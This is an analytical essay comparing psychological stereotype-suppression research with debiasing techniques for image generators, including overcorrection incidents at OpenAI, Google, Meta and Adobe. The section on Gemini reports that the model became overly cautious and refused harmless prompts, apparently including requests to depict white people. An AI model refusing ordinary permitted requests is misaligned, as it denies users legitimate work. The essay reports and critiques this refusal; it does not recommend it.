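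Kennedy's own experiments produced something close to the reverse of the skinhead results. In one with 24 participants, people who had suppressed stereotypes of the African poor sat closer to an African student's belongings than the control group did. Kennedy calls this a positive rebound, arguing that stereotypes of poor people who receive aid include favourable traits as well as unfavourable ones. But Kennedy had allowed beforehand for a positive response, a negative response or none. If sitting closer and sitting further away both count as rebound, seat choice can't test whether rebound exists.

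### Judging a man of unstated race

Another experiment by Wyer and colleagues comes close to testing displacement in people. They asked 124 students to describe a day in the life of a Black or Asian American man, and told some of them to avoid stereotypes. In another room, a different experimenter gave the students a story about a man called Robert, who did three hostile, three unintelligent, three passive and three intelligent things. The story either gave Robert the same race as the first man or didn't mention race. Students then rated Robert on a nine-point scale, where a higher score meant a closer fit to the stereotype of the first man's group.

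| Robert's race | After suppression | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 5.17 | 4.65 |
| Same as the first man's | 5.07 | 4.99 |

Suppression raised the score significantly when the story didn't mention Robert's race, but not when it did. Wyer and colleagues concluded that students were on guard against stereotyping a Black or Asian American man but saw no such danger with a man of unstated race. The increase when race was unstated is reasonably clear, but the evidence that suppression's effect differed between the two conditions is weaker, because a direct test of that difference was not significant.

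Some students may have pictured Robert as white by default. If so, traits from the suppressed stereotype moved to an unmarked group. But students who had just written about a Black man may equally have pictured Robert as Black, and then this would be ordinary rebound. The published results don't show which race they pictured. A better test would have people suppress a stereotype about Black men and then judge a man whom the story describes as white.

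The experiment also tested both negative and positive stereotypes. A higher score meant that Robert seemed more hostile and less intelligent to students who had written about a Black man, but smarter, more respectful and less aggressive to those who had written about an Asian American man.

Monteith and colleagues describe a related experiment by the same three researchers that did focus on a negative trait. Participants answered a questionnaire about Black Americans. One group was told to suppress stereotypes, a second was told only that the survey came from a student group concerned with racial equality, and a control group was told neither. All then read about Donald, a man of unstated race who behaved somewhat aggressively. The first two groups both considered him more aggressive than the control group did. Here too, the questionnaire may have led some participants to imagine that Donald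 was Black.

Suppressing a stereotype may also affect how people see themselves. In *When Not Thinking Leads to Being and Doing*, Wyer, Mazzoni and colleagues (2010) asked 80 students to describe inventors or mathematicians, and told half of them to avoid stereotypes. On a reaction-time test, students who had suppressed the inventor stereotype associated themselves more with creativity than students who had described inventors without that instruction. Students who had suppressed the mathematician stereotype likewise associated themselves more with logic. The students' direct ratings of themselves did not change. The students were clearly outside the stereotyped groups, but both traits were flattering, so the result can't show that negative traits spread in the same way.

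### Does the habit of stereotyping rebound?

In *When Suppressing One Stereotype Leads to Rebound of Another*, Geeraert (2013) proposed a different kind of spread and distinguished three accounts of what suppression leaves active in the mind. To see how they differ, suppose someone avoids the stereotype of skinheads for five minutes and then describes an elderly woman.

- On a conceptual account, the stereotype of skinheads stays active. It has little to do with the woman, so the description should not change.
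- On a featural account, separate traits such as aggression stay active, and the writer may make the woman more aggressive.
- On a procedural account, the activity of stereotyping stays active, and the writer makes the woman a more typical old lady, perhaps frail and forgetful.

Geeraert used five experiments to argue for the procedural account. In the first three, people who had suppressed one stereotype wrote more stereotypically about members of both that group and a different one. In the fourth, suppression made it easier to recognise words that fitted a stereotype. In the fifth, suppression affected people's assessments of stereotype use, but Geeraert found no effect on their general reliance on mental shortcuts. This makes it less likely that suppression had simply left people too tired to think carefully.

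If Geeraert is right, people who suppress a stereotype about one group then stereotype a second group more, but with the second group's own stereotype rather than the suppressed traits. Someone who had suppressed the idea that Black men are criminals would not start to see white men as criminals, unless they already associated white men with crime. The second group's stereotype may be negative, positive or mixed, and the effect would count as displacement only if that stereotype was negative.

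The experiments with Robert and Donald fit the featural account better, because participants applied the suppressed traits to someone who did not clearly belong to the group. Both processes could occur, but they would affect unmarked groups differently. People could apply the suppressed traits to anyone, while the effect of a general habit of stereotyping would depend on whether people hold a stereotype of the unmarked group. In summarizing his results, Geeraert refers to people who belong to "the same or a different stereotype" and makes no claim about unmarked groups.

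### Judgments of white people

Research on attitudes to white people offers some further evidence, though none from suppression experiments. In the seating study in *The space between us*, white participants sat further from a Black partner when they were at risk of appearing racist, and the more active the stereotype of white people as racist was in their minds, the further away they sat. Concern about prejudice can therefore accompany a negative stereotype of an unmarked group. But this stereotype is about prejudice itself and was not transferred from Black people.

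Cooley, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Complex intersections of race and class*, studied the effects of learning about white privilege, the advantages white people have because of their race. Across two studies with 1,189 participants, some people read a text about white privilege before reading about Kevin, a man in poverty. Big Think reports that the descriptions of Kevin were identical except for his race. Among participants with liberal views on social issues, the text on privilege reduced sympathy for the white Kevin. These participants also blamed him more for his poverty and gave less weight to causes outside his control. Cooley added in a VICE article, *The Disturbing Thing I Learned Studying White Privilege and Liberals*, that the text did not increase sympathy for the Black Kevin.

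Although a lesson meant to reduce racism led to harsher judgments of a white man, this was not displacement. Participants did not try to suppress a stereotype, and the lesson did not make them think better of the Black man, so no negative judgment had moved from him to the white man. The text also gave them a reason to judge the white man differently, because a reader who learns that white people have advantages may infer that a poor white man wasted his. No independent replication of the two studies appears to have been published.

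## How are stereotypes in image generators suppressed?

In the skinhead experiments, suppression began with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Developers of image generators can also change the training data, the model's weights or the process that turns noise into a picture. Most corrections set a target mix, such as equal numbers of men and women, and adjust the generator until its output comes close, without forbidding any kind of picture. This limits the comparison with people, because only a ban on some content corresponds to what psychologists call suppression.

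### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest correction changes the prompt before the generator receives it. When users type "a photo of a CEO", a hidden program adds a word such as "female" or "Asian" to some of these requests, in proportions set by the developer. A language model can also do the rewriting, as in the experiments of Barve and colleagues. Another approach adds an instruction that names no group, such as "Please avoid gender bias".

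Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, compared both approaches on Stable Diffusion 3. They generated 12 pictures for each of 100 professions and scored the results from 0 (only one group appears) to 1 (all groups are equally common). The uncorrected model scored 0.17 for gender, which corresponds to about 92% of pictures showing the more common gender in the average profession. The instruction raised the score to 0.29 (about 85%), and assigning a gender in each prompt raised it to 0.73 (about 63%).

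The instruction "Please avoid gender bias" is close to what psychologists tell participants in stereotype suppression experiments. The gender skew fell slightly while the instruction was in effect, so on average suppression did not immediately strengthen the stereotype (an effect called immediate enhancement).

Assigning a gender works better, but it causes errors when the prompt already implies one. When Fu and colleagues tried "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", the method made some of the figures women. Google's Gemini drew criticism for similar errors in 2024.

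### Changing the training data

Developers can also correct the data before training. Filtering removes unwanted images or captions. Reweighting keeps all the data but gives some examples more weight, for instance by showing the model the dataset's few pictures of female engineers more often.

Either way, the developer has to train a model on the new data, which is expensive for a large generator. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that the results can be hard to predict, because removing toxic content can introduce new biases and removing some undesired content can expose more of it. The studies they cite are a reason for caution, but they examined text classifiers and how models memorise their training data, not stereotypes in image generators.

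Balanced training data may not be enough to prevent stereotypes. AlDahoul and colleagues found an even split of men and women in a sample of SDXL's training data, but the model still drew mostly men.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix

Some early prompt-based methods added group words only when they recognised an occupation from a list. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, wanted a correction that would also work for occupations it had never encountered. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that its faces would match a mix chosen by the developer. For gender, one round of training works as follows:

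1. The model generates 24 pictures from a prompt that names an occupation.
2. A face detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates how likely it is to be male or female.
3. The method draws 24 labels at random from the target mix. For equal shares, this is like tossing a coin 24 times. It gives one label to each picture, in the arrangement that requires the smallest total change to the faces.
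4. It works out how often each picture would receive each label over many such draws.
5. The more frequent label becomes the picture's target if the picture receives it in at least 80% of draws. Otherwise the picture has no target in this round.
6. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier's estimate for each face moves towards its target.

Suppose 20 of the 24 faces look male and four look female. The number of "female" labels varies from draw to draw, but the ten most female-looking faces get one at least 80% of the time, so their target is female, even though six of them look male. The ten most male-looking faces have a male target, and the four in between have none. The method therefore focuses on the faces that need the least change.

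The quantity that training reduces in step 6 is the distributional alignment loss:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [cᵢ ≥ C] × CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of pictures, xᵢ is one picture, yᵢ is its target label and h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate. The cross-entropy, CE, is large when the classifier assigns the target label a low probability. The term in square brackets is 1 if the confidence cᵢ from step 4 is at least the threshold C, which is 0.8 here, and 0 otherwise.

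On its own, this loss would reward any picture that satisfied the classifier, even a distorted one, so Shen and colleagues added two more terms. The first penalises differences from the picture the original model makes from the same starting noise, but only lightly for a face that has to change. The second penalises faces that do not resemble any in a collection of real photographs.

The generator makes a picture in about 20 steps. Calculating exactly how each weight affected the picture requires multiplying the effects of these steps together, and the result becomes so large and erratic that training fails. Shen and colleagues left out the effects that carry over from one step to the next, and training then worked.

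In the main experiments, they trained a small set of extra weights in the text encoder on 1,000 occupations and tested them on 50 others. The table gives the average difference between the shares of any two groups, so 0 means equal shares. The race categories were Asian, Black, Indian and a fourth that combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, because the classifiers could not reliably tell those three apart.

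| Model | Gender (maximum 1) | Race (maximum 0.5) | Gender and race combined (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Corrected for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Corrected for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender gap of 0.67 means that one gender appears in about 84% of the pictures for the average occupation, and a gap of 0.23 means about 62%. The 0.23 figure exaggerates the remaining skew, because 60 pictures from a perfectly balanced model would show a gap of about 0.10 by chance.

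The correction was weaker when the wording changed. Shen and colleagues took 40 prompts from real captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." On these prompts, correcting the model for both attributes reduced the racial gap only from 0.39 to 0.30, compared with 0.42 to 0.09 on the standard wording.

### Side effects of the fine-tuning

Correcting one attribute can disturb another. The model corrected only for race had a slightly larger gender gap than the original. In the model corrected for both gender and race, old people made up 15% of faces, down from 20%. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% old people, the share rose to 24.8%, and the gains on gender and race remained.

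They also tested prompts unrelated to occupations. For "a beautiful painting of woman" in the style of a named artist, they compared 36 pictures from the original model with 36 from the corrected one. The corrected model still drew women, as it should. It drew more Asian women than before, but not similarly more Black or Indian women. The fine-tuning had aimed for equal shares of all four racial groups in occupations, and only part of that change carried over to a prompt outside the training set.

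The lead author also checked a small number of pictures for loss of quality. Some faces had an unnatural texture, some cartoons were noisier, and the corrected model seemed worse at drawing Snoop Dogg. The original model sometimes produces unnatural pictures too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A more serious problem appeared when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net, the part of the model that removes the noise. The classifier then labeled some pictures as one gender while the lead author saw the other. The measured gap can therefore be low partly because the model has learned to produce pictures that the classifier mislabels. Shen and colleagues recommend changing the text encoder instead, and they used separately trained classifiers for their tests.

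### Editing the weights with a formula

The gender fine-tuning took about 48 hours on eight specialised processors. Unified Concept Editing, a method by Gandikota and colleagues, computes new weights in under a minute once the developer has specified the desired outputs. It builds on TIME, which edits image generators, and MEMIT, which edits language models.

The method changes the layers through which the prompt affects the picture, called cross-attention. In each of these layers, two matrices (grids of numbers) convert the embedding of each piece of the prompt into a "key" and a "value". The keys determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and the values determine what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing replaces both matrices and leaves the other weights alone. For each matrix, it looks for the W that makes this sum as small as possible:

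Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − tᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

- W is the new matrix, and W₀ is the original one.
- cᵢ is the embedding of a concept to edit, such as "doctor".
- tᵢ is the output that the developer wants for that concept.
- pⱼ is the embedding of a concept to preserve, such as "teacher".
- ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector, which here measures the size of an error.
- Σᵢ adds up the errors for all the edited concepts, and Σⱼ does the same for the preserved ones.

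The first part is small when the edited concepts produce the desired outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same outputs as before. The second part is needed because the same matrix processes every word, so an edit that produces more images of female doctors could otherwise produce more images of female teachers too.

The sum has a single lowest point, where its derivative with respect to W is zero. Solving for that point gives the new matrix directly, without any training:

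W = (Σᵢ tᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so cᵢcᵢᵀ is a square matrix, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix. Gandikota and colleagues add one preserved vector for each dimension of the embedding so that the inverse exists.

The same formula serves three purposes, and only the desired output tᵢ differs:

- **Erasing** gives a concept the output of another one. An artist's name, for example, gets the original output for "art".
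- **Moderating** gives a concept such as "nudity" the original output for an empty prompt.
- **Debiasing** keeps the concept and adds group attributes to it: tᵢ = W₀(cᵢ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …). Here a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", and α₁ and α₂ set how much of each to add.

The developer cannot calculate the right values of α in advance, so the method generates test pictures, counts the men and women in them with CLIP, adjusts each α according to the remaining gap and recomputes the matrices. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the method adds it to the preserved concepts so that later edits disturb it less. The edited model's "doctor" is presumably close enough to both genders that the starting noise determines which one appears.

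Gandikota and colleagues tested about three dozen professions with 250 pictures each. The average gender gap, on the same scale as in the table above, fell from 0.67 to 0.22. For construction workers, it fell from 1.00 (every picture showed the same gender) to 0.06. But the gap grew for some professions that had been nearly balanced, from 0.06 to 0.40 for counsellors and from 0.15 to 0.31 for writers. The measure doesn't record which gender was in the majority, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the edit overcorrected. Interference from edits to other professions is a plausible cause, since they introduced the preserved list to limit such interference.

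The edits also had little effect on occupations outside the edited list. When Shen and colleagues applied the method to 37 occupations and tested it on their own set of 50, the gender gap fell only from 0.67 to 0.59.

Gandikota and colleagues found that attributes such as race and gender depend on each other. In their tests, the prompt "a black person" produced 48% men, while "a native american person" produced 96%. Changing the racial mix can therefore change the gender mix too, which may be why the model that Shen and colleagues corrected only for race had a larger gender gap.

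### What newer methods changed

In 2025 and 2026, researchers kept the idea of a target mix but looked for ways to reach it more precisely or with less computation. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LightFair*, also fine-tune the text encoder, but without classifying pictures during training. They found that CLIP's embedding of "CEO" is closer to the average embedding of pictures of men, while its embedding of "nurse" is closer to the average for pictures of women. Occupations with a larger gap between the two distances tended to have more skewed pictures. Their training moves each occupation's embedding until it is equally far from both averages. They report that this takes about a quarter of the training effort of earlier methods.

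*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffLens, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates a picture. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so DiffLens first trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity into a larger number of distinct features. It then calculates how much each feature contributes to, say, a face looking male, and turns the most influential features up or down until the mix of faces is balanced.

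For four occupations in Stable Diffusion, DiffLens reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.56 to 0.05, about the same level as fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues achieved. For race, DiffLens reduced the measure only from 0.56 to 0.40, while the fine-tuning reached 0.20. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify. In a separate model of faces, they inspected features that included short hair, moustaches and a side pose. The pose was linked to both age and gender because it often appeared in pictures of older men. Changing such a feature to alter the gender mix could also change how old people look or how they stand.

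FairImagen changes the embedding of the prompt without changing the model's weights. Fu and colleagues start from prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in which the groups' embeddings differ. They remove these directions from the embedding of every new prompt, so that the embedding of "CEO" carries less information about gender. Removing them can make people look androgynous, so they add back a random amount of group information.

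*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes a method that corrects each picture during generation. The method assigns the picture a target group and, after the first few steps, estimates what the finished picture will look like. CLIP compares this estimate with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person". The method then adjusts the prompt's embedding towards the target and repeats the check at later steps.

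LightFair, by Han and colleagues, and the method of Kim and colleagues have similar recommended timing, although they seem to rest on opposite assumptions. Han and colleagues argue that gender appears late in the image generation process, while Kim and colleagues argue that it is largely settled early. Han and colleagues use their corrected text encoder after the first quarter of the process, and Kim and colleagues also skip the earliest steps. Both groups found that waiting much longer makes the correction less effective, because the person's main features have already formed.

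Kim and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using a measure on which 0 means equal shares:

| Method | Gender imbalance | Racial imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| LightFair | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| CLIP-guided denoising | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The figures in the first three rows, including their margins of error, are identical to those Han and colleagues published. Kim and colleagues probably copied them and measured only their own method, on six professions that may differ from the earlier ones, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The racial result is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the choice of professions could easily explain the gender difference between the last two methods.

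Fu and colleagues compared methods on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, and found that the much older technique of assigning a group in the prompt beat FairImagen and the other methods they tested.

| Method | Gender score (0 to 1) | Race score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| "Please avoid gender bias" or similar | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| FairImagen | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Group assigned in each prompt | 0.73 | 0.44 |

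With only 12 pictures per profession, a generator that picked men and women with equal probability would score about 0.77 for gender. FairImagen's score of 0.56 is therefore closer to balance than it looks. Fu and colleagues treat assigned prompts as an upper limit, because someone has to write them for each picture. FairImagen also had an advantage with historical prompts, for which it kept producing mostly men.

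Stable Diffusion 3 dates from 2024. Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or internal calculations, so outsiders cannot apply them to the leading commercial generators.

### Forbidding content or setting a mix

Erasing and debiasing have different goals in the formula of Gandikota and colleagues. Erasing an artist's style should remove it completely, but about half of the doctors should still be men after a successful debiasing of "doctor". The human equivalent of debiasing would be asking students to think of a white bear half of the time, which Wegner and colleagues did not do.

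When psychologists ask people to suppress a thought or a stereotype, they tell them what to avoid without saying what should replace it. Some methods for image generators do the same. Safe Latent Diffusion, which developers use against violent or sexual pictures, takes a description of the unwanted content alongside the user's prompt. At every step of generation, it steers the picture towards the prompt and away from the description. Negative prompts work similarly.

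A developer can also use this kind of steering to produce a mix of social groups. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, He, Xue and colleagues (2024) put the names of social groups in place of the unwanted content. They generated 100 pictures of a "person", found that 74% were men, and made the model steer away from men more strongly than from women. In the next 100 pictures, 48% were men, and the share was 49% after they adjusted the strengths again. For skin colour, one round of the same procedure reduced the share of the two lightest of six skin types from 63% to 35%, close to the 33% that equal shares would give. The developer stops adjusting when a group reaches its target share, so the group still appears in the pictures.

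The aim is therefore a better guide than the technique. The table sorts the methods by what the developer specifies.

| What the developer specifies | Method | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Content to keep out | Instructions such as "Please avoid gender bias" | Prompt |
| Content to keep out | Filtering | Training data |
| Content to keep out | Unified Concept Editing, when erasing or moderating | Weights |
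| Content to keep out | Safe Latent Diffusion | Generation process |
| A target mix | Assigning groups in rewritten prompts | Prompt |
| A target mix | Reweighting | Training data |
| A target mix | Fairness fine-tuning, LightFair, and Unified Concept Editing when debiasing | Weights |
| A target mix | DiffLens, CLIP-guided denoising, and the method of He, Xue and colleagues | Generation process |
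| Information to remove, with some then restored | FairImagen | Prompt embedding |

Filtering fits the psychologists' sense of suppression less well than the other methods in its group. A person who suppresses a thought already has it, whereas a model trained only on filtered data may never learn the removed content. FairImagen is a borderline case because it removes the link between an occupation and a group without forbidding either. Men can still appear as chief executives, but the prompt no longer favours them as strongly.

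Most published corrections for gender and race set a target mix. Erasure experiments are closer to the human studies, even when they erase nudity or an artist's style rather than a stereotype.

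## Are the known overcorrections a form of rebound?

The known overcorrections are not rebound, which can appear only after suppression ends. Several companies publicly overcorrected their image generators, which drew Black popes and racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and one seemed to avoid drawing white people at all. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, write that such efforts to reduce bias have sometimes backfired. In these cases, however, the correction was still running, and the stereotype had become rarer.

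### Extra words in DALL-E 2 prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The aim, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, was to produce pictures that better reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

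The announcement did not explain the technique, but users exposed it with prompts that stop mid-sentence. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt returned a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". A hidden program had probably added a word to the end of each prompt, and DALL-E 2 had drawn it on the sign.

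In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, AI ethics researcher Casey Fiesler called the change a "band-aid" because the bias was still in the system. If the correction only edited prompts, removing it could return the bias to its earlier level (relapse) but not push it above that level (rebound).

It isn't clear that DALL-E 2 overcorrected. OpenAI's figure measures whether users noticed diversity. It doesn't give each group's share of the images, so nobody can compare them with the world's population. In the audit by Luccioni and colleagues, published the following year, DALL-E 2 had the lowest share of women of the three systems tested. The correction may not have covered the prompts used in the audit, but the result gives no sign of a surplus of women.

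### Gemini's two failures

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, acknowledged the inaccuracies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google apologizes for AI bot generating inaccurate images of 'diverse' historical figures*. The app had shown the US Founding Fathers and the pope as Black, Native American or Asian. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*.

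The next day Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, described two separate failures:

- Google had tuned the app to show a range of people for open requests, such as football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range would be wrong.
- Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended. It treated some harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them.

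The second failure seems to have affected requests for white people in particular. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, wrote that Gemini seemed to resist drawing them at all. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that should get an accurate picture, and said Google had not wanted the app to refuse any group. He did not explain why the model classified these prompts as sensitive, and he gave no refusal rates, so the size of the difference between groups is unknown.

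By the definitions used here, the historical pictures are overcorrections because they were inaccurate, and Google itself accepted accuracy as a target. The refusals are a different kind of error, since a refused prompt produces no picture in which to count people. Neither error is rebound, and a prompt for the Founding Fathers could not have shown rebound, because an accurate picture already contains only white men.

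### Similar errors at Meta and Adobe

*Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (Axios, 1 March 2024) reported the same problem in Imagine, Meta's image generator for Instagram and Facebook. Imagine drew Black popes, and it drew a group of Asian women when asked for people in American colonial times. For "Professional American football players", it drew only women. That last result fits no plausible target, whether equal shares of men and women, the actual workforce or historical fact.

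Three days later, PetaPixel repeated the historical prompts and got more accurate pictures (*Meta's AI Image Generator Accused of Making 'Woke' Pictures Like Google*, 2024). Meta may have changed something over the weekend, but a few pictures are not enough to confirm it.

*Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Firefly also produced images of Black Vikings and Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. When Albergotti asked for a comic book character who was an old white man, only one of four pictures matched. The others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. An Adobe customer had complained about the same thing in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini episode. Firefly's correction overrode an explicit request for a white man, whereas OpenAI had designed its technique for prompts that didn't specify race or gender.

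Commentators disagreed about the cause. Albergotti blamed generators' technical inability to distinguish cases where their designers wanted diversity from cases where they wanted accuracy. He also quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who blamed Google's political culture. Adobe's case favours the technical explanation, since Adobe had a different culture and trained Firefly on stock, openly licensed and public domain pictures. Both explanations are compatible with the overcorrections coming from a rule that people chose and applied too widely.

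### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Screenshots show that errors occur but not how often, because people share the worst ones. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors using 756 groups of participants in historical events. The researchers used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders each group included. Two people checked a sample of these labels and found about 93% correct.

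Wan and colleagues then used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to generate images of each group, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories. The table shows the DALL-E 3 results for race, averaged over two versions of the instruction.

| Measure | No added instruction | Diversity instruction | Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia |
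|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the most common race | 77.4% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on which races are present | 64.9% | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Surplus racial groups per picture | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The accuracy figures make the results look better than they are. Each is the share of the seven categories that a picture gets right, so a picture that shows only the wrong race still scores 71%, because it gets only two categories wrong. On the second measure, the average picture got about two and a half categories wrong without the instruction and three with it.

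Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as an 11% fall in accuracy and a 182% rise in excess diversity, both relative changes. The second figure can mislead because it averages a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender, and the gender figure is large mainly because DALL-E 3 had almost no excess to begin with. One row of gender results is identical for both generators, which may be a copying error. Such an error would hardly affect the average, because the other version of the instruction gave nearly the same excess.

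In the condition shown in the table's right-hand column, a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and added the facts to the prompt, while the diversity instruction stayed in place. Accuracy was higher than with no instruction. The errors apparently occurred because the generator lacked the context to determine when diversity was wrong. If asking for diversity made errors unavoidable, adding facts should not have removed them.

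DALL-E 3 is an imperfect control because OpenAI already rewrites its prompts. This rewriting could explain part of the surplus of 1.3 groups that appeared without any added instruction, although classifier errors could too. Stable Diffusion 2 is a cleaner comparison because it has no hidden rewriter. Its accuracy on which races were present also fell with the instruction, but only from 63.7% to 59.7%.

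Rewriting prompts can also make pictures fit the request less well when no historical facts are involved. Barve and colleagues' rewritten prompts reduced stereotypical content by half or more, but the new pictures were often more generic and sometimes lost what was specific to the request. In interviews, 17 people described what they expected from prompts such as "a photo of a French person" and then compared pictures. They often found the stereotypical pictures closer to their expectations. A mismatch with expectations is a weaker objection to rewriting than a false picture of the Founding Fathers, because the expectations may themselves be stereotypes.

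### A correction with no stopping point

Outsiders cannot see the uncorrected version of a commercial generator. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar overcorrections in SDXL and compares them with the original model. DeCoDi, the method that produced them, extends Safe Latent Diffusion. After a short warm-up, it steers the image away from a list of unwanted features at each step.

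The researchers chose one attribute to reduce for each of three occupations. For each occupation they made 200 pictures with the original model and 200 with DeCoDi, using a fixed list of random seeds. Two people labelled every picture without knowing which model had made it.

| Occupation | Attribute to reduce | Original | With DeCoDi | Change in another attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | White | 88.5% | 11.25% | Young: 68.5% to 26.5% |
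| Nurse | Female | 99.5% | 13% | Elderly: 2% to 33.5% |
| CEO | Elderly | 55.75% | 0.5% | White: 94% to 52.75% |

All three corrections far overshot an even mix. Nurses went from almost all women to 87% men, and 87.5% of the CEOs were now young. Kupssinskü and colleagues acknowledge that the CEO pictures were as biased as before, but in a different direction.

The method pushes every picture away from the same group with the same strength, so it doesn't stop at a chosen balance. A developer who wants half of the nurses to be women has to treat some pictures differently from others, or count the results and adjust, as He, Xue and colleagues did with similar steering. Prompt wording can also be too strong, depending on the generator. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, a pilot study of five occupations, found that controlled prompts made the pictures from Google's Imagen 4 much more diverse and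 had little effect on those from DALL-E 3, but often made those from Grok-2 Image uniform.

Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that other attributes changed because the model represents age, race and gender in overlapping ways. The firefighter results are the best evidence for this, because the list of unwanted features for firefighters contained nothing about age. The other two lists may have caused some of the changes directly. The nurse list included "young female", and suppressing that could make the people in the images older. The CEO list included "white hair", which the model might have partly treated as a reference to race.

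The exact percentages are uncertain, since the two labellers agreed on age in only about half of the original CEO images and on race in 74% of the corrected firefighter images. But the changes are too large for labelling errors to explain.

Of the methods in these episodes, DeCoDi is the most similar to telling a person what not to think about. It reduced the unwanted attribute by 55 to 87 percentage points, whereas immediate enhancement would have increased it. Rebound could not appear in this experiment, because switching DeCoDi off restores the original generator.

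### The case for a backlash effect

These episodes could still be called a backlash against suppression, if "backlash" means any harm that a correction causes. The developers tried to make pictures fairer, and some pictures came out worse than if they had done nothing. Wan and colleagues confirmed this for historical accuracy.

Ironic process theory predicts that trying to avoid something brings that same thing back. Gemini drew fewer white people than an uncorrected version would have, and DeCoDi produced fewer female nurses, whereas rebound would have meant more of each. The closest human parallel to these overcorrections is the experiment by Pressly and Devine, in which people who objected to stereotyping Black people overcorrected.

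The training of DALL-E 2 provides a better candidate for backlash. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this created or amplified demographic biases, for example for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* indicates that this happened because women appeared disproportionately often in the removed pictures, so the model learned from fewer pictures of women. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and relied more on specific ones.

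This case has the right control, an unfiltered model, and suppression did make a stereotype worse. However, the filters targeted sexual and violent content, which did not come back. Instead, a bias against drawing women increased. As with the firefighters' age, the correction changed something linked to its target.

Baum and Villasenor's tests of DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 might suggest that a stereotype can weaken for some prompts and strengthen for others. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt specified a diverse group, and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little. For "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

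But the rewritten prompts for the successful person did not specify race, gender or age, so the generator used its own defaults. Nobody has shown that those defaults were weaker before OpenAI introduced the correction. All 20 pictures were alike, so the share also could not have been any higher. The simplest explanation is that the stereotype was already there and the correction was not applied to this prompt.

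### Have the old defaults returned?

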